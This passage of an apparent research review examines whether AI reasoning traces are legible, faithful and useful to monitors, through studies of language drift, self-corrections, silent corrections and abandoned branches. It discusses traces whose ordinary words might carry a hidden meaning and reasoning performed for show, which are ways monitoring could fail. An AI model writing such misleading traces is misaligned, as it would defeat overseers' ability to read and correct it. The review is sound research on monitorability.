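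Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on "language drift" also limits the reward a model can reach, and they take this as a bad sign for monitoring. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because they define drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's output, which includes both the trace and the answer. Suppose people give a certain wrong answer 10% of the time. If a model gives it 0.1% of the time, that answer adds 0.1 × log(0.1/0.001), or about 0.46, to the divergence. If the model gives it once in a million times, it adds about 1.15. Drift therefore grows without limit as the probability of the wrong answer approaches zero, even if every trace is in plain English.

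They acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model writes humanlike traces but gets right answers on problems people get wrong, it must be using the words in a new sense. But the model could also write correct reasoning in ordinary words. Its traces would then differ from what people write about those problems, and might be easier to follow.

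Their experiments are more informative, though small. They trained versions of three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, some by reinforcement learning and some on worked solutions. Other small models then read part of a trace, without the question, and guessed the answer. Traces from the Llama and Gemma versions trained by reinforcement learning were harder to use, even when the two versions were about equally accurate. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. The contrast with Qwen is the more interesting result, because models that had imitated worked solutions could be expected to have some advantage. It fits their hypothesis that language drifts when a model has to learn something new.

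Forcing a model to keep its traces readable may reduce its performance. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and Sullivan and Koller note that a penalty for mixing made the traces more readable but lowered performance. They add that bilingual people also mix languages, so the mixing may not be drift in their sense.

### Ordinary words with another meaning

The most difficult case for legibility is a trace that reads normally but whose words serve a different function for the model. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the "reasoning tokens", which the model uses to carry information from one computation to the next, from the "reasoning text", which is what a reader of English takes the same tokens to mean. The two need not match, and when they don't, a judge would still give the trace full marks for legibility and a reader would see no sign that anything was wrong.

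In one mild example, a model that Sullivan and Koller trained used "the cost of the dog" for the cost of grooming the dog. This is a small shift in what the phrase refers to, and a careful reader can work it out.

The more striking evidence comes from models trained from scratch on artificial tasks. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) taught half-billion-parameter models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A line such as "close 5 7 c12 c9" means the search has finished with the cell at (5, 7), which is 12 moves from the start and an estimated 9 from the goal. Because each line has an exact meaning, a program can check whether a trace is valid.

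Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze was paired with a search through a different one. Models trained on the swapped traces did about as well as models trained on the right ones, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy without consistently making the traces more valid.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found something similar with artificial grade-school math problems. Models trained on swapped traces still answered 82% of familiar problem types correctly, but never produced a valid trace. Even a model trained only on valid traces produced invalid ones for 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems.

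The swapped traces need not have carried a hidden meaning. The models may have benefited only from the extra computation that comes with more tokens, or solved the problem internally and written the trace only because they were trained to. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* notes that its experiments don't measure whether a trace is a faithful record of the computation. The models were also tiny and learned their whole language from the researchers' data, so the results may not apply to large models, which start with the usual meanings of English words.

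*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that reducing traces to only numbers and symbols had little effect on performance in two types of calculation. In the full traces, a word like "therefore" may contribute little to the answer, even though a number like 419,430 means what a reader thinks it means.

The most direct check for hidden meaning in ordinary prose is Lanham and colleagues' rewording test. They found no sign of it, but they tested only short traces from a 2023 model. The evidence is therefore weak both for and against a hidden code in the fluent traces of large reasoning models.

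### Whose reading counts?

The three kinds of measure differ in their intended reader. For Emmons and colleagues, the reader is the person who asked the question, with that person's language and expertise. By this standard, a terse proof can be legible if a mathematician asked for it but not if a schoolchild did. Sullivan and Koller give an everyday example in the clipped style that users call "Claudish", after Anthropic's models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." A programmer will probably understand that only owners can merge changes into the project, but most other people won't.

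Another model may be able to read a trace that people can't. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who compressed text until people couldn't read it, with little loss for language models. But even a model closely related to the writer may not understand the trace well. Sullivan and Koller used as readers copies of the same model that were trained in the same way but with different random seeds. The Llama and Gemma copies trained by reinforcement learning understood each other less well than those trained on worked solutions.

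*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) usefully distinguishes what a trace contains from what its reader can extract. For monitoring to work, the trace must contain information about the model's output that the prompt doesn't already provide. An ideal reader could extract all of that information, but a real reader extracts less, so the reader to test is the one who will rely on the trace. For a company that screens millions of responses, that reader will usually be another model.

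### What length does to a reader

A trace can be too long for people to follow. The average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' sample would fill several pages. Participants in a study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that traces were too long and repetitive and had no summary. They also had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a trace branched or corrected itself.

Emmons and colleagues' rubric doesn't penalize length as such, so it may not capture much of this burden. Length seems to help weak models, though. Roytburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between a trace's length and its transfer utility, presumably because longer traces leave out fewer steps. A developer who shortens traces to spare human readers could therefore make them less useful to a small monitoring model.

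### What a summary gains and loses

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, measured the gain in readability. They took DeepSeek-R1's traces for questions about the timing of events and had GPT-4o-mini summarize each in under 100 words. They also tested explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, and short, correct traces that a program generated. Each group of 25 people rated one kind of text on a five-point scale.

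The original traces scored 3.46 for how well readers could follow each step, and the summaries scored 4.54. Mental demand fell from 4.65 to 2.87. The program's traces did best on most of the readability questions. The originals differed from the other texts in style as well as length, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from brevity.

One of the ratings was for "faithfulness", but it covered gaps in the reasoning and agreement with the facts in the question. Neither shows whether the text matches what R1 did.

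When Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on the different texts, three of them reached higher accuracy with R1's original traces than with the summaries or any other text. The program's traces, which people generally found the most readable, were among the worst for training. Readable text therefore isn't always the best for training another model, though this result doesn't show that R1 itself would reason worse if its traces were easier to read.

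A summary also hides whether the original was readable. A summarizer can omit a line such as "Ear illusions", guess at its meaning or report that it makes no sense, and only the last of these would alert a reader. Customers who receive fluent summaries therefore can't tell whether a model's language is drifting. Roytburg and colleagues left closed models out of their study because they would have been comparing other models' traces with rewritten text. Emmons and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, could grade Gemini's internal traces. Developers with such access could publish separate legibility and coverage scores for the trace and its summary. Outsiders could then see how much of the readability came from the summarizer and how much reasoning it left out.

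## How does each definition judge a self-correction?

The revision from 20 to 19 in the 66666 trace is an open correction, because the model writes that it made a mistake and both answers are in the text. More often, a model that checks a result just confirms it. A model can also make a silent correction, where it writes an error and later carries on as if it had written the right thing. Good evidence about silent corrections is scarce.

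### From 20 to 19

Open corrections do best under completeness, because the trace shows why the model gave up its first answer. In the 66666 trace, the leading zero is less clearly a cause of the answer than the conversion is. The model proposes the leading zero only after reaching 19 and rechecking the arithmetic, so it may explain why the two figures differ without being a reason for choosing 19.

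A strict test of causal relevance would pass the decision to convert the number but fail the model's admission that its old answer was wrong. Bogdan and colleagues found that the decision sharply raised the chance of a correct answer. The sentences that sound most like a correction, in which the model writes that it must have made a mistake and suggests a cause, come after the decimal value. By then the model would probably have answered 19 whether or not it wrote them.

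The correction limits how far a simulator can apply the shortcut. A simulator that stopped reading at 5 × 4 = 20 would predict 20 bits for every five-digit number in base 16. That is right for 86666, whose first digit is 1000 in binary, but wrong for 16666. A simulator could learn this from arithmetic alone, but only the trace shows that the model tries the shortcut first. If the altered prompt tells the model to answer immediately for 66666, a simulator that has read the trace has good reason to predict 20.

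The trace is legible as long as the reader can tell which figure the model ends up using. The model makes this harder by returning to 5 × 4 = 20 after the explanation.

Corrections like this one seem rare or common depending on where researchers look. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every candidate answer in a trace, then examined the text between each candidate and the next. Across eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, more than 90% of these passages left the answer unchanged, and for most models less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The change from 20 to 19 would be one of these corrections.

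Kang and colleagues' method can't detect a correction made before the model has any answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) labelled the steps of 1,260 responses and the links between them, and found that models check intermediate steps about three times as often as final answers (19.1 versus 6.1 times per trace). When a later step openly contradicted an earlier one, the later step was more likely to be correct, and much more likely to lead to a correct final answer. Many useful corrections therefore probably happen too early for Kang and colleagues to count.

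Lee and colleagues' result depends on automatic labels for the links, which are harder to get right than labels for the steps. On traces that people had annotated, their best model scored 0.65 for links and 0.87 for step types, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lee and colleagues also report that the links, which describe how the text fits together, don't match the causal influence between steps measured inside the model. A correction that the text appears to rely on may therefore have had little effect.

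### A false step in the middle of a trace

Xiong and colleagues test whether corrections control what follows by inserting errors into reasoning traces. They take a trace for a multiple-choice question, add a step that misstates the options, and let the model write the rest. In one version, the added step shifts the labels, so that the text of option B appears as option C. In the other, it changes the content of the option the model had chosen, so that this option is no longer correct.

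Under this definition, two outcomes are faithful. The model can openly reject the false step and keep its original conclusion, or follow the step and change its conclusion as the step implies. If the labels are shifted, a model that had concluded B and accepts the new list should now conclude C. If an option is altered, a model that accepts the change should choose a different option. Any other combination scores zero.

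Each false step also comes in two forms. The forward form begins "Let me check the options again" and gives the wrong list. The backtracking form begins "Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in". Xiong and colleagues insert each one near the beginning, the middle and the end of the trace, which makes twelve versions per trace. They tested six open models on the 198 hardest GPQA questions and 88 factual questions from MMLU. These are the GPQA results, averaged over the three positions:

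| Model | Shifted labels, forward | Shifted labels, backtracking | Altered option, forward | Altered option, backtracking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 28.8% | 39.5% | 53.7% | 60.1% | 45.5% |
| R1-8B | 32.5% | 45.6% | 47.9% | 58.4% | 46.1% |
| R1-14B | 41.6% | 61.4% | 53.7% | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| R1-32B | 46.4% | 62.9% | 55.5% | 66.4% | 57.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.4% | 68.8% | 54.3% | 68.9% | 58.1% |
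| Skywork-OR1-32B | 40.4% | 62.6% | 57.4% | 63.2% | 55.9% |

The larger models did better, but even the best failed in about two of five cases. The averages on MMLU were somewhat higher, from 49.2% to 68.2%.

On GPQA, every model scored higher with the backtracking form. The gap was widest for QwQ with shifted labels, which scored 69% with the backtracking form and 40% with the forward form. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a backtracking step prompts the model to re-evaluate, while a forward step is easier to overlook. But the difference may also come from the wording, because the backtracking form appeals to a reliable outside source and the forward form gives no reason to believe the new list. A fairer comparison would use a sentence such as "Wait, I misread the options." The gap is less consistent on MMLU, where three of the six models scored higher with the forward form when the step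 altered an option.

The failures include silent corrections. In one MMLU question about children aged 13 to 15, QwQ originally concluded "B) 19%". The inserted list moved 19% to option C. QwQ did not flag the list as wrong or use it, and again concluded "B) 19%". In another failure, the model explicitly rejected the inserted options, which a reader would take as a return to its earlier reasoning, but it then chose B instead of its original answer, C.

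Such mismatches were less common when the model openly rejected the step than when it followed it. This is encouraging for open corrections, but the scoring favors them. A model that rejects the step passes by keeping its original conclusion, which would also happen if neither the step nor the rejection had any effect, whereas a model that follows the step has to change its conclusion to pass.

The inserted errors are also unusually easy to ignore. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes errors by how much evidence the rest of the text provides against them. When a model miscopies a number, the correct one is still in the question or an earlier step. When it miscalculates a new number, the text contains no correct version, and repeating the wrong number can make it seem supported. The paper therefore predicts that models recover most easily from copying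 errors. Xiong and colleagues' false lists resemble copying errors, since the real options are still in the prompt. The models they tested might silently revert less often after making a calculation error themselves.

### A false conclusion at the end

Xiong and colleagues' second experiment edits the trace's conclusion and compares immediate answers with answers given after an explanation. It also measures whether the answer stage adopts the edited conclusion. The direct version of the edit adds two sentences presenting a wrong option as the final answer. In the plausible version, GPT-4o-mini writes a short argument for the wrong option.

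On GPQA, the models gave the planted answer between 19.5% (QwQ) and 46.4% (R1-14B) of the time, averaged over both versions and both ways of answering. On MMLU, the rates ranged from 13.4% (QwQ) to 81.8% (R1-32B). The larger models were generally more likely to adopt a conclusion that came with an argument. In the condition with a written explanation, R1-32B adopted 42.8% of the plausible conclusions on GPQA but only 17.4% of the direct ones.

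For one MMLU question about a percentage of people from Tunisia, the edited trace ended on option B, 39%. QwQ answered B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could write an explanation first, it described 39% as inconsistent with the data and answered A, 24%.

Overall, however, QwQ's answers depended little on whether it wrote an explanation. Its answers with and without one agreed in 83.8% of cases on GPQA, the highest rate of the six models. Xiong and colleagues treat this agreement as a sign that the trace alone determined the answer. But QwQ was also the least likely to adopt the planted conclusion, so its answers often seem to have agreed because it ignored that conclusion both times. Its answer may have come from earlier parts of the trace, or from the question without much help from the trace.

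Whether ignoring the conclusion is unfaithful depends on which part of the trace the answer is supposed to match. If a long trace supports A but an inserted final sentence switches to B, an answer of A contradicts that sentence but agrees with everything before it. Xiong and colleagues care more about consistency than accuracy here, because someone monitoring a trace needs its conclusion to match what the model does next.

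This test also penalizes open corrections more than the first test does. An answer stage that explains why the trace ended on the wrong option gets the same zero as one that changes the answer without comment. Under completeness, the two should receive different verdicts.

### Does "wait, let me check" do any work?

A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so it is harder to tell whether the check mattered. Such checks use many tokens. In Kang and colleagues' sample, the text after the first candidate answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also checked more on easier problems, where checking was less necessary.

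Zhao and colleagues give examples of checks that score close to zero on their True-Thinking Score, which measures how much altering a step changes the model's confidence in its answer. In one, the model calculates the side of an octagon as about 4.142 inches and rounds it to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", works out the same expression to more decimal places, and rounds to 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005. In a trigonometry problem, the researchers altered the numbers in a check until it was plainly false, and the model's confidence in its answer changed by less than a hundred-billionth. The paper doesn't give the share of all self-checks that score this low.

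A low score is unsurprising when the check repeats a result already in the text. In a more revealing experiment, the researchers took cases in which the model had written a correct check, corrupted the numbers before it, and asked for the answer. In some of these cases the model followed the corrupted numbers and got the answer wrong, even though the correct check was still in the text. When the researchers then pushed the model's internal activity in the direction associated with high-scoring steps, the model recovered the correct answer in up to about 51% of these cases. The check evidently contained enough information to fix the answer, but the model hadn't been using it.

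But in this experiment the model only reads a check it wrote before the numbers were corrupted, and doesn't get to write a new one afterward. A check is mainly meant to catch errors, and a model that ignores an old check might still catch the error by writing a new one. Resampling from just before the check would test this better.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closer to defending such passages. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its eventual answer at each point in the trace. They also had another language model label the steps written as backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realization. If these steps were only for show, they should be as common when the probe's confidence is high as when it isn't.

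Boppana and colleagues tested whether stated changes of mind reflect real uncertainty, using DeepSeek-R1's traces for 522 MMLU questions. In 215 of the traces, the probe had at least 90% confidence in the final answer throughout. These traces contained about 2 stated changes of mind per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such statements usually reflect real uncertainty.

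Their abstract puts this more strongly, claiming that changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The figures don't support that. If both groups of traces were equally long, the confident ones would contain

(215 × 0.020) / (215 × 0.020 + 307 × 0.045) ≈ 24%

of all the changes of mind. The confident traces may well have been shorter, which would reduce this share, but it would probably still be too large for "almost exclusively".

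The timing is also unclear. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20% in the probe's confidence within ten steps of a stated change of mind. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, as if the change had happened before the model wrote about it. This pattern disappeared on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, the stated changes of mind tended to come before the jumps. The results also changed substantially with the size of the window, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between the jumps and the stated changes.

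An average can hide differences between traces, as two of the paper's examples show. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe stayed above 90% on the same answer throughout. When asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, R1 first favored the Python 2 answer. At step 38 it considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to a new answer.

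The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhao and colleagues ask whether a check changes the answer, while Boppana and colleagues ask whether statements of doubt appear when the model is in fact undecided. A check can reflect real doubt without changing the answer, as when a model is 70% sure of an answer and the check confirms it. The passages they study also differ. Recomputing an octagon's side to more decimal places involves hardly any doubt, and a sudden realization about Python versions isn't a routine check. The papers would directly conflict only if the same sentence reflected real uncertainty in one study and counted as decoration in the other, and even then both descriptions could be true.

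They also agree that models write a good deal after the answer is settled. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of the correct answer inside nine open models and found a similar pattern. Of the mismatches it detected between this probability and the text, 58% were steps that the model wrote after the probability had stabilized.

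Li and colleagues add that the model's answer never changed during these steps. This partly follows from their definition, since they chose steps where the signal hardly moved. Their replacement test is stronger evidence. When they replaced the text of such steps, final accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

A check that only confirms a result therefore usually fails causal relevance. It doesn't make the trace incomplete, because a trace can name every cause of the answer and also include checks that don't affect it. It makes the trace unsound, in Luo and colleagues' sense, if the trace describes the check as settling an answer that was never in doubt.

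A simulator could get some use from such passages. In Boppana and colleagues' sample, 59% of the responses were outside the confident group. On the same assumption about length, a simulator that reads a stated change of mind can raise its estimate that the response is outside that group to about 76%. It may then expect the model to be less stable on a slightly altered question. This is modest evidence, and a routine recalculation probably provides less. In terms of legibility, each check is easy to read, but together they lengthen the trace and make the important steps harder to find.

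### Errors that disappear without comment

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* contains the main search for silent corrections, which it calls restoration errors. In one example, a tree has 100 bananas left after Raj has cut some down. He has eaten 70 of them and has twice as many left in his basket, and the question is how many the tree had at first. GPT-4o calls the number in the basket y and writes y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it writes y = 2 × 70 = 140 and gets the right total of 310. It never mentions that the first equation was wrong.

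In another example, Bernadette's drive to a film premiere takes 16 minutes and Wayne's takes 4, and she wants to arrive 5 minutes before him. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes that she must leave 9 minutes before he arrives. In the next step it gives the correct figure, 21 minutes, and then calculates that she should leave 17 minutes before he does.

The search covered five models without a reasoning mode. Silent corrections made up at most 0.12% of their correct responses on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems that includes these two. The rate ranged from 0.44% to 2.07% on MATH and from 0.22% to 2.14% on MMLU's mathematics and physics questions. The latest version of the paper moves these figures to an appendix and presents them as a negative result, with no evidence of silent corrections except in cases where the model had probably seen the question in training and may have remembered the answer.

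Even these low rates may be too high, because the evaluator, a language model, made mistakes when flagging errors. Two of the five printed examples don't fit the paper's definition. In one, DeepSeek V3 calculates a negative price for a banana, then writes that the question may contain an error and that it will continue with the positive value, so the change isn't silent. In the other, the evaluator writes that the supposed mistake affected the final answer, which would mean the model hadn't corrected it.

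The evidence for memorization is also thin, as the paper acknowledges. It shows that models can recall the wording of some old competition problems, but not that they remembered the questions on which they made silent corrections. A simpler explanation for the banana problem would be that the model reread "twice as many" in the prompt and recovered, as one would expect after a copying error.

These rates don't apply to reasoning models, whose traces are longer and contain more errors to recover from. Lee and colleagues found that most of the wrong steps in such traces aren't used to derive the final answer, but the model openly corrects some of those unused steps. Li and colleagues classify 5.2% of their mismatches as silent error correction, but they use the term differently. They look for a stretch in which the internal signal and the text differ on whether the model has reached the answer,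 followed by a return to agreement. This could happen without any false statement in the trace, for instance if the model settles on an answer a few steps before writing it down.

Under completeness, a silent correction leaves a gap in the trace. The banana trace shows the calculation that leads to 310, but not why the model replaced 2 × y with 2 × 70. If the model reread the question or remembered the answer, the trace omits a cause of the final answer. We also can't tell whether the model misunderstood the problem and then recovered, or had the right relation all along and wrote it down badly. The false first equation accurately records the reasoning only in the first case.

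Causal relevance counts against the false step for a different reason. The answer doesn't depend on it, so replacing y = 2 × y with another wrong equation would probably still have led to 310. The later step, y = 2 × 70, may well pass the same test, which would make the trace as a whole partly faithful. The trace is also somewhat less legible, because each line is clear but readers have to notice the contradiction and work out for themselves which equation to disregard.

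A simulator may still predict GPT-4o's answer correctly when the trace contains an error that the model never acknowledged. Suppose Raj has eaten 80 bananas in the altered question. A simulator that reads the whole trace will probably ignore the faulty equation, apply the later one and predict 100 + 80 + 160 = 340. If GPT-4o understood the problem and only made a slip in the notation, it will also answer 340.

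If the model had instead remembered 310, that memory would not help with the new number. The faulty equation might then lead to a wrong answer, and a simulator that trusted the trace would be wrong too. Whether a silent correction spoils prediction therefore depends on where the correction came from, which the trace doesn't show. Researchers could investigate the source by changing the numbers in the flagged problems and comparing the models' accuracy with their accuracy on similar problems where the original trace had no such error.

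## How does each definition judge an abandoned branch?

A model can abandon a branch by explaining why it is wrong, or by moving on without saying whether it is wrong. It can also leave a branch but keep using something it worked out there, without referring back to the branch.

Suppose a model has to choose a day for a committee meeting. The prompt contains the members' diaries, the room bookings and an agenda. The model starts with Monday (candidate A), sees that the treasurer is away and rules it out. It turns to Tuesday (B), adds up the agenda items to get three hours and begins to check the room. Then it writes "Alternatively, Wednesday" and never returns to Tuesday. On Wednesday (C), everyone is free and the room is available from one to four, which the model says is long enough. It answers Wednesday.

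In this invented trace, the model refutes Monday and drops Tuesday. But "long enough" relies on the three hours it calculated while considering Tuesday, so part of a dropped branch implicitly supports the answer.

### How often models leave a branch open

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, counted such cases in traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used logic-grid puzzles, planning tasks and the 24 Game, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. They converted each trace into a tree and used a program to check whether a branch, when the model left it, could still have led to a correct solution.

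When Qwen left a branch that could still have succeeded, it usually did so without explicitly closing it (84% of cases on the logic puzzles and 82% on the 24 Game). It later returned to 43% of the branches it had left open on the logic puzzles, 71% on the 24 Game and 22% on the planning tasks. It returned much less often to workable branches it had wrongly rejected, in 21%, 18% and 1.5% of cases respectively.

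Qwen also sometimes rejected a branch and later reasoned from it again, usually without saying that it had reopened the branch. On the logic puzzles, only about 4% of the results it reused this way contributed to the final answer, but 33% did when the original rejection had been a mistake. In those cases the model had reversed its decision, but a reader would have found only the rejection in the text.

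The figures for workable branches are rough, because four expert annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps the method flagged as abandoning a branch too early. The annotators saw the reconstructed tree as well as the text, since readers can rarely tell from the text alone whether a branch could still have worked.

### Is a rejected option part of the cause?

The model answered Wednesday instead of Monday because the treasurer was absent on Monday, though that absence has nothing to do with whether Wednesday is suitable. If the treasurer had been free, the model would probably have stopped at Monday. The absence therefore counts as a cause of the answer under the hint test, and the trace mentions it.

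An abandoned branch is more closely connected to the answer when only one option can be right. A model may then choose C purely because it has eliminated A and B, which makes both refutations premises of the answer.

A refutation can also be wrong and still satisfy completeness. If the model misread the diary and the treasurer was free on Monday, the trace's statement about the treasurer is false, but it is the model's real reason for rejecting Monday.

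Tuesday is harder to judge because the trace gives no reason for abandoning it. If the prompt mentions that the chair dislikes Tuesdays, and the model moved on because of this, the trace omits a cause. But the model may have switched by chance, in which case there was no further reason to report. To tell the difference, a researcher could rerun the model many times from that point, with and without the remark about the chair.

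Unmentioned influences seem to affect when models change course. In the multiple-choice experiments in *Thought Branches*, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. The hint may have made the model less likely to question a branch heading toward the hinted answer, and a reader of the trace would not be able to tell that a doubt was missing.

A model can also abandon a candidate answer without writing about it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason in their internal states instead of in text. In 32% of cases, the model favored one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it. This figure doesn't measure how often written traces omit such switches.

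### Why causal relevance gives two answers

A researcher could test whether the refutation of Monday made a difference by deleting it from the finished trace and asking the model for the answer. If the model still answers Wednesday 99 times out of 100, the refutation appears to have had little effect. The researcher could instead go back to the point just before the refutation and let the model write the rest again. If 30 of 100 continuations now end in Monday, this second test suggests that the refutation was important.

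The results are compatible. Once the trace contains a full argument for Wednesday, the model is unlikely to return to Monday. At the earlier point, Wednesday hasn't come up yet, and the model may accept Monday if it misses the treasurer's absence.

The figure of 30 may understate the effect, because the diary is still in the prompt and the model can notice the absence later. The correction in *Thought Branches* for ideas that return would exclude continuations where the model notices it.

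Resampling is the better test of a refutation, because a refutation mainly makes the model try something else. Deletion is more useful for finding results that the model reuses. The answer would still rely on the Tuesday passage if deleting it made the model recalculate the length of the meeting or express doubt that the room was free for long enough.

The dropped leading-zero check in the 66666 trace is an example of such reuse. When Bogdan and colleagues blocked later text from drawing on it, the effect was strong both at sentence 43, where the model detects the conflict between 19 and 20, and at the eventual explanation.

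### Do failed branches affect what follows?

The main evidence comes from Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* They collected traces from ten reasoning models on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions, with 16 traces per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted each trace into a graph and marked the steps that belonged to failed attempts. The main measure was

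failed-step fraction = failed steps / all steps.

Here, a step counts as "failed" if it is in a branch that the model abandoned, even if the step is correct. A trace that reaches a wrong answer without abandoning any branch therefore has no failed steps and scores zero.

Feng and colleagues compared traces for the same question and found that those with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct, for all ten models and in both subjects. This fraction predicted correctness more consistently than trace length or the amount of checking. They also generated 64 traces for each of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition. Choosing the trace with the lowest fraction for each problem raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing at random.

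Next they edited traces to see whether failed branches cause errors. They took 80 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, all with wrong final answers. They cut each off after its first or last failed branch, then kept the branch, removed it or replaced it with a short summary. The model continued each version eight times. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

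| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias later reasoning even after the model has backtracked. If so, these branches are causally relevant, though their effect is mostly harmful. In three of the four comparisons, replacing the branch with a summary gave most of the benefit of removing it, so the harm may come more from the detailed text than from the information about what failed.

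However, the experiment probably overstates the effect. Every trace ended in a wrong answer, so the chance of success will have fallen, on average, as the model wrote more. Returning to an earlier point would therefore tend to help, regardless of what the removed passage contained. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that some failed traces reach the right answer when the model simply generates a new continuation from just before the failure. A fairer comparison would also remove passages of similar length from branches the model kept.

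Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, provide evidence that doesn't depend on this kind of editing. They put a failed solution in the prompt, told the model to verify it and then had the model solve the problem. Accuracy usually fell, although the strongest commercial models were affected much less. On the 24 Game, the new solutions were closer in structure to the failed one than solutions written without it, even when the prompt labeled the failed solution as wrong.

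Recognizing that a draft was wrong didn't always undo its influence. On ten hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B was right 51.9% of the time without a failed draft and 17.5% of the time with one. When it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it was still right only 28.5% of the time. Models in the Nemotron family recovered much better after rejecting a draft. The drafts were complete solutions, often by other models. Cheng and colleagues leave to future work whether branches in a model's own trace have the same effect.

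If they do, a written refutation may not end a branch's influence. The model could rule out Monday but keep looking only for afternoon slots because it had started that way. The trace would show that the model rejected Monday without showing that it had carried over the afternoon restriction.

### Is it bad to switch?

Other studies also find frequent switching in unsuccessful traces. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that incorrect responses contained 418% more changes of approach and 225% more tokens than correct ones. That is about 5.2 times as many changes in 3.3 times as much text, or only about 60% more per token. *SteadyThought* (2026) reports that models often find a promising line of reasoning early, one that would lead to the right answer, but then keep switching, so a dropped branch like Tuesday may have been a good one.

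*Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) associates more branching and exploration with higher accuracy, which seems to contradict this. But it compares different models and prompting styles, whereas Feng and colleagues compare one model's attempts at the same question. A stronger model may explore more than a weaker one and still do best on the attempts where its early ideas succeed.

The ARBOR results also suggest that leaving a workable branch wastes effort more often than it causes a wrong answer. Among completed traces of similar length on the same task, those in which Qwen left a workable branch were about as likely to be wrong as the others (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no difference). The typical detour took up 21% of the trace. These findings are compatible with Feng and colleagues' result, because their measure also counts branches that the model was right to give up. A trace with many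 of those may be one where the model was struggling.

### What a dead end tells a simulator

Suppose the altered prompt has the treasurer free on Monday. A simulator that has seen only the original answer may predict Wednesday again, since nothing about Wednesday has changed. The most useful part of the trace for this question is the abandoned branch, which shows that the model tried Monday first and rejected it because the treasurer was unavailable. A simulator that has read the trace can therefore predict Monday.

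But a refutation may include only the first obstacle the model found. The model stopped checking Monday once it saw that the treasurer was away, so the trace contains nothing about Monday's room bookings. If the room is also taken, the model may reject Monday for that reason, so the simulator has to check the rest of the prompt itself.

If the altered prompt instead makes Wednesday impossible, the trace suggests the model will choose Tuesday over Monday, because it never ruled Tuesday out. The prediction is less certain this time, since the model may find a problem with Tuesday when it finishes checking. Qwen tended to return to dropped branches more often than to rejected ones, which fits this prediction, although those returns happened within a single trace and not on an altered question.

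A simulator also shouldn't take the switch away from Tuesday as evidence that the model tends to avoid Tuesdays. On another run, the model might finish the room check and choose Tuesday. The experiments by Mayne and colleagues and by Hase and Potts tested whole explanations or traces, so they don't show how much abandoned branches contribute to a simulator's predictions. Researchers could test this by giving simulators the same trace with and without those branches.

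### What branches cost a reader

Much of a trace may be unconnected to the final answer. In Qwen's correct traces, Li, Wang and colleagues found that steps outside the chain leading to the answer took up 38% of the tokens on the logic puzzles, 64% on the 24 Game and 86% on the planning tasks. A reader has to read all this and track which options are still open. It's also easy to miss a reused result such as the three hours, since people in Levy and colleagues' study were barely better than chance at identifying which steps influenced later ones.

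An obvious remedy is to remove the branches. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, describe a way of deciding what to keep. They turn a trace into a graph of claims, with arrows from premises to conclusions, and identify the claims that make up the solution as well as every claim that leads to them. The size of this part relative to the whole is

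|V_sol| / |V|,

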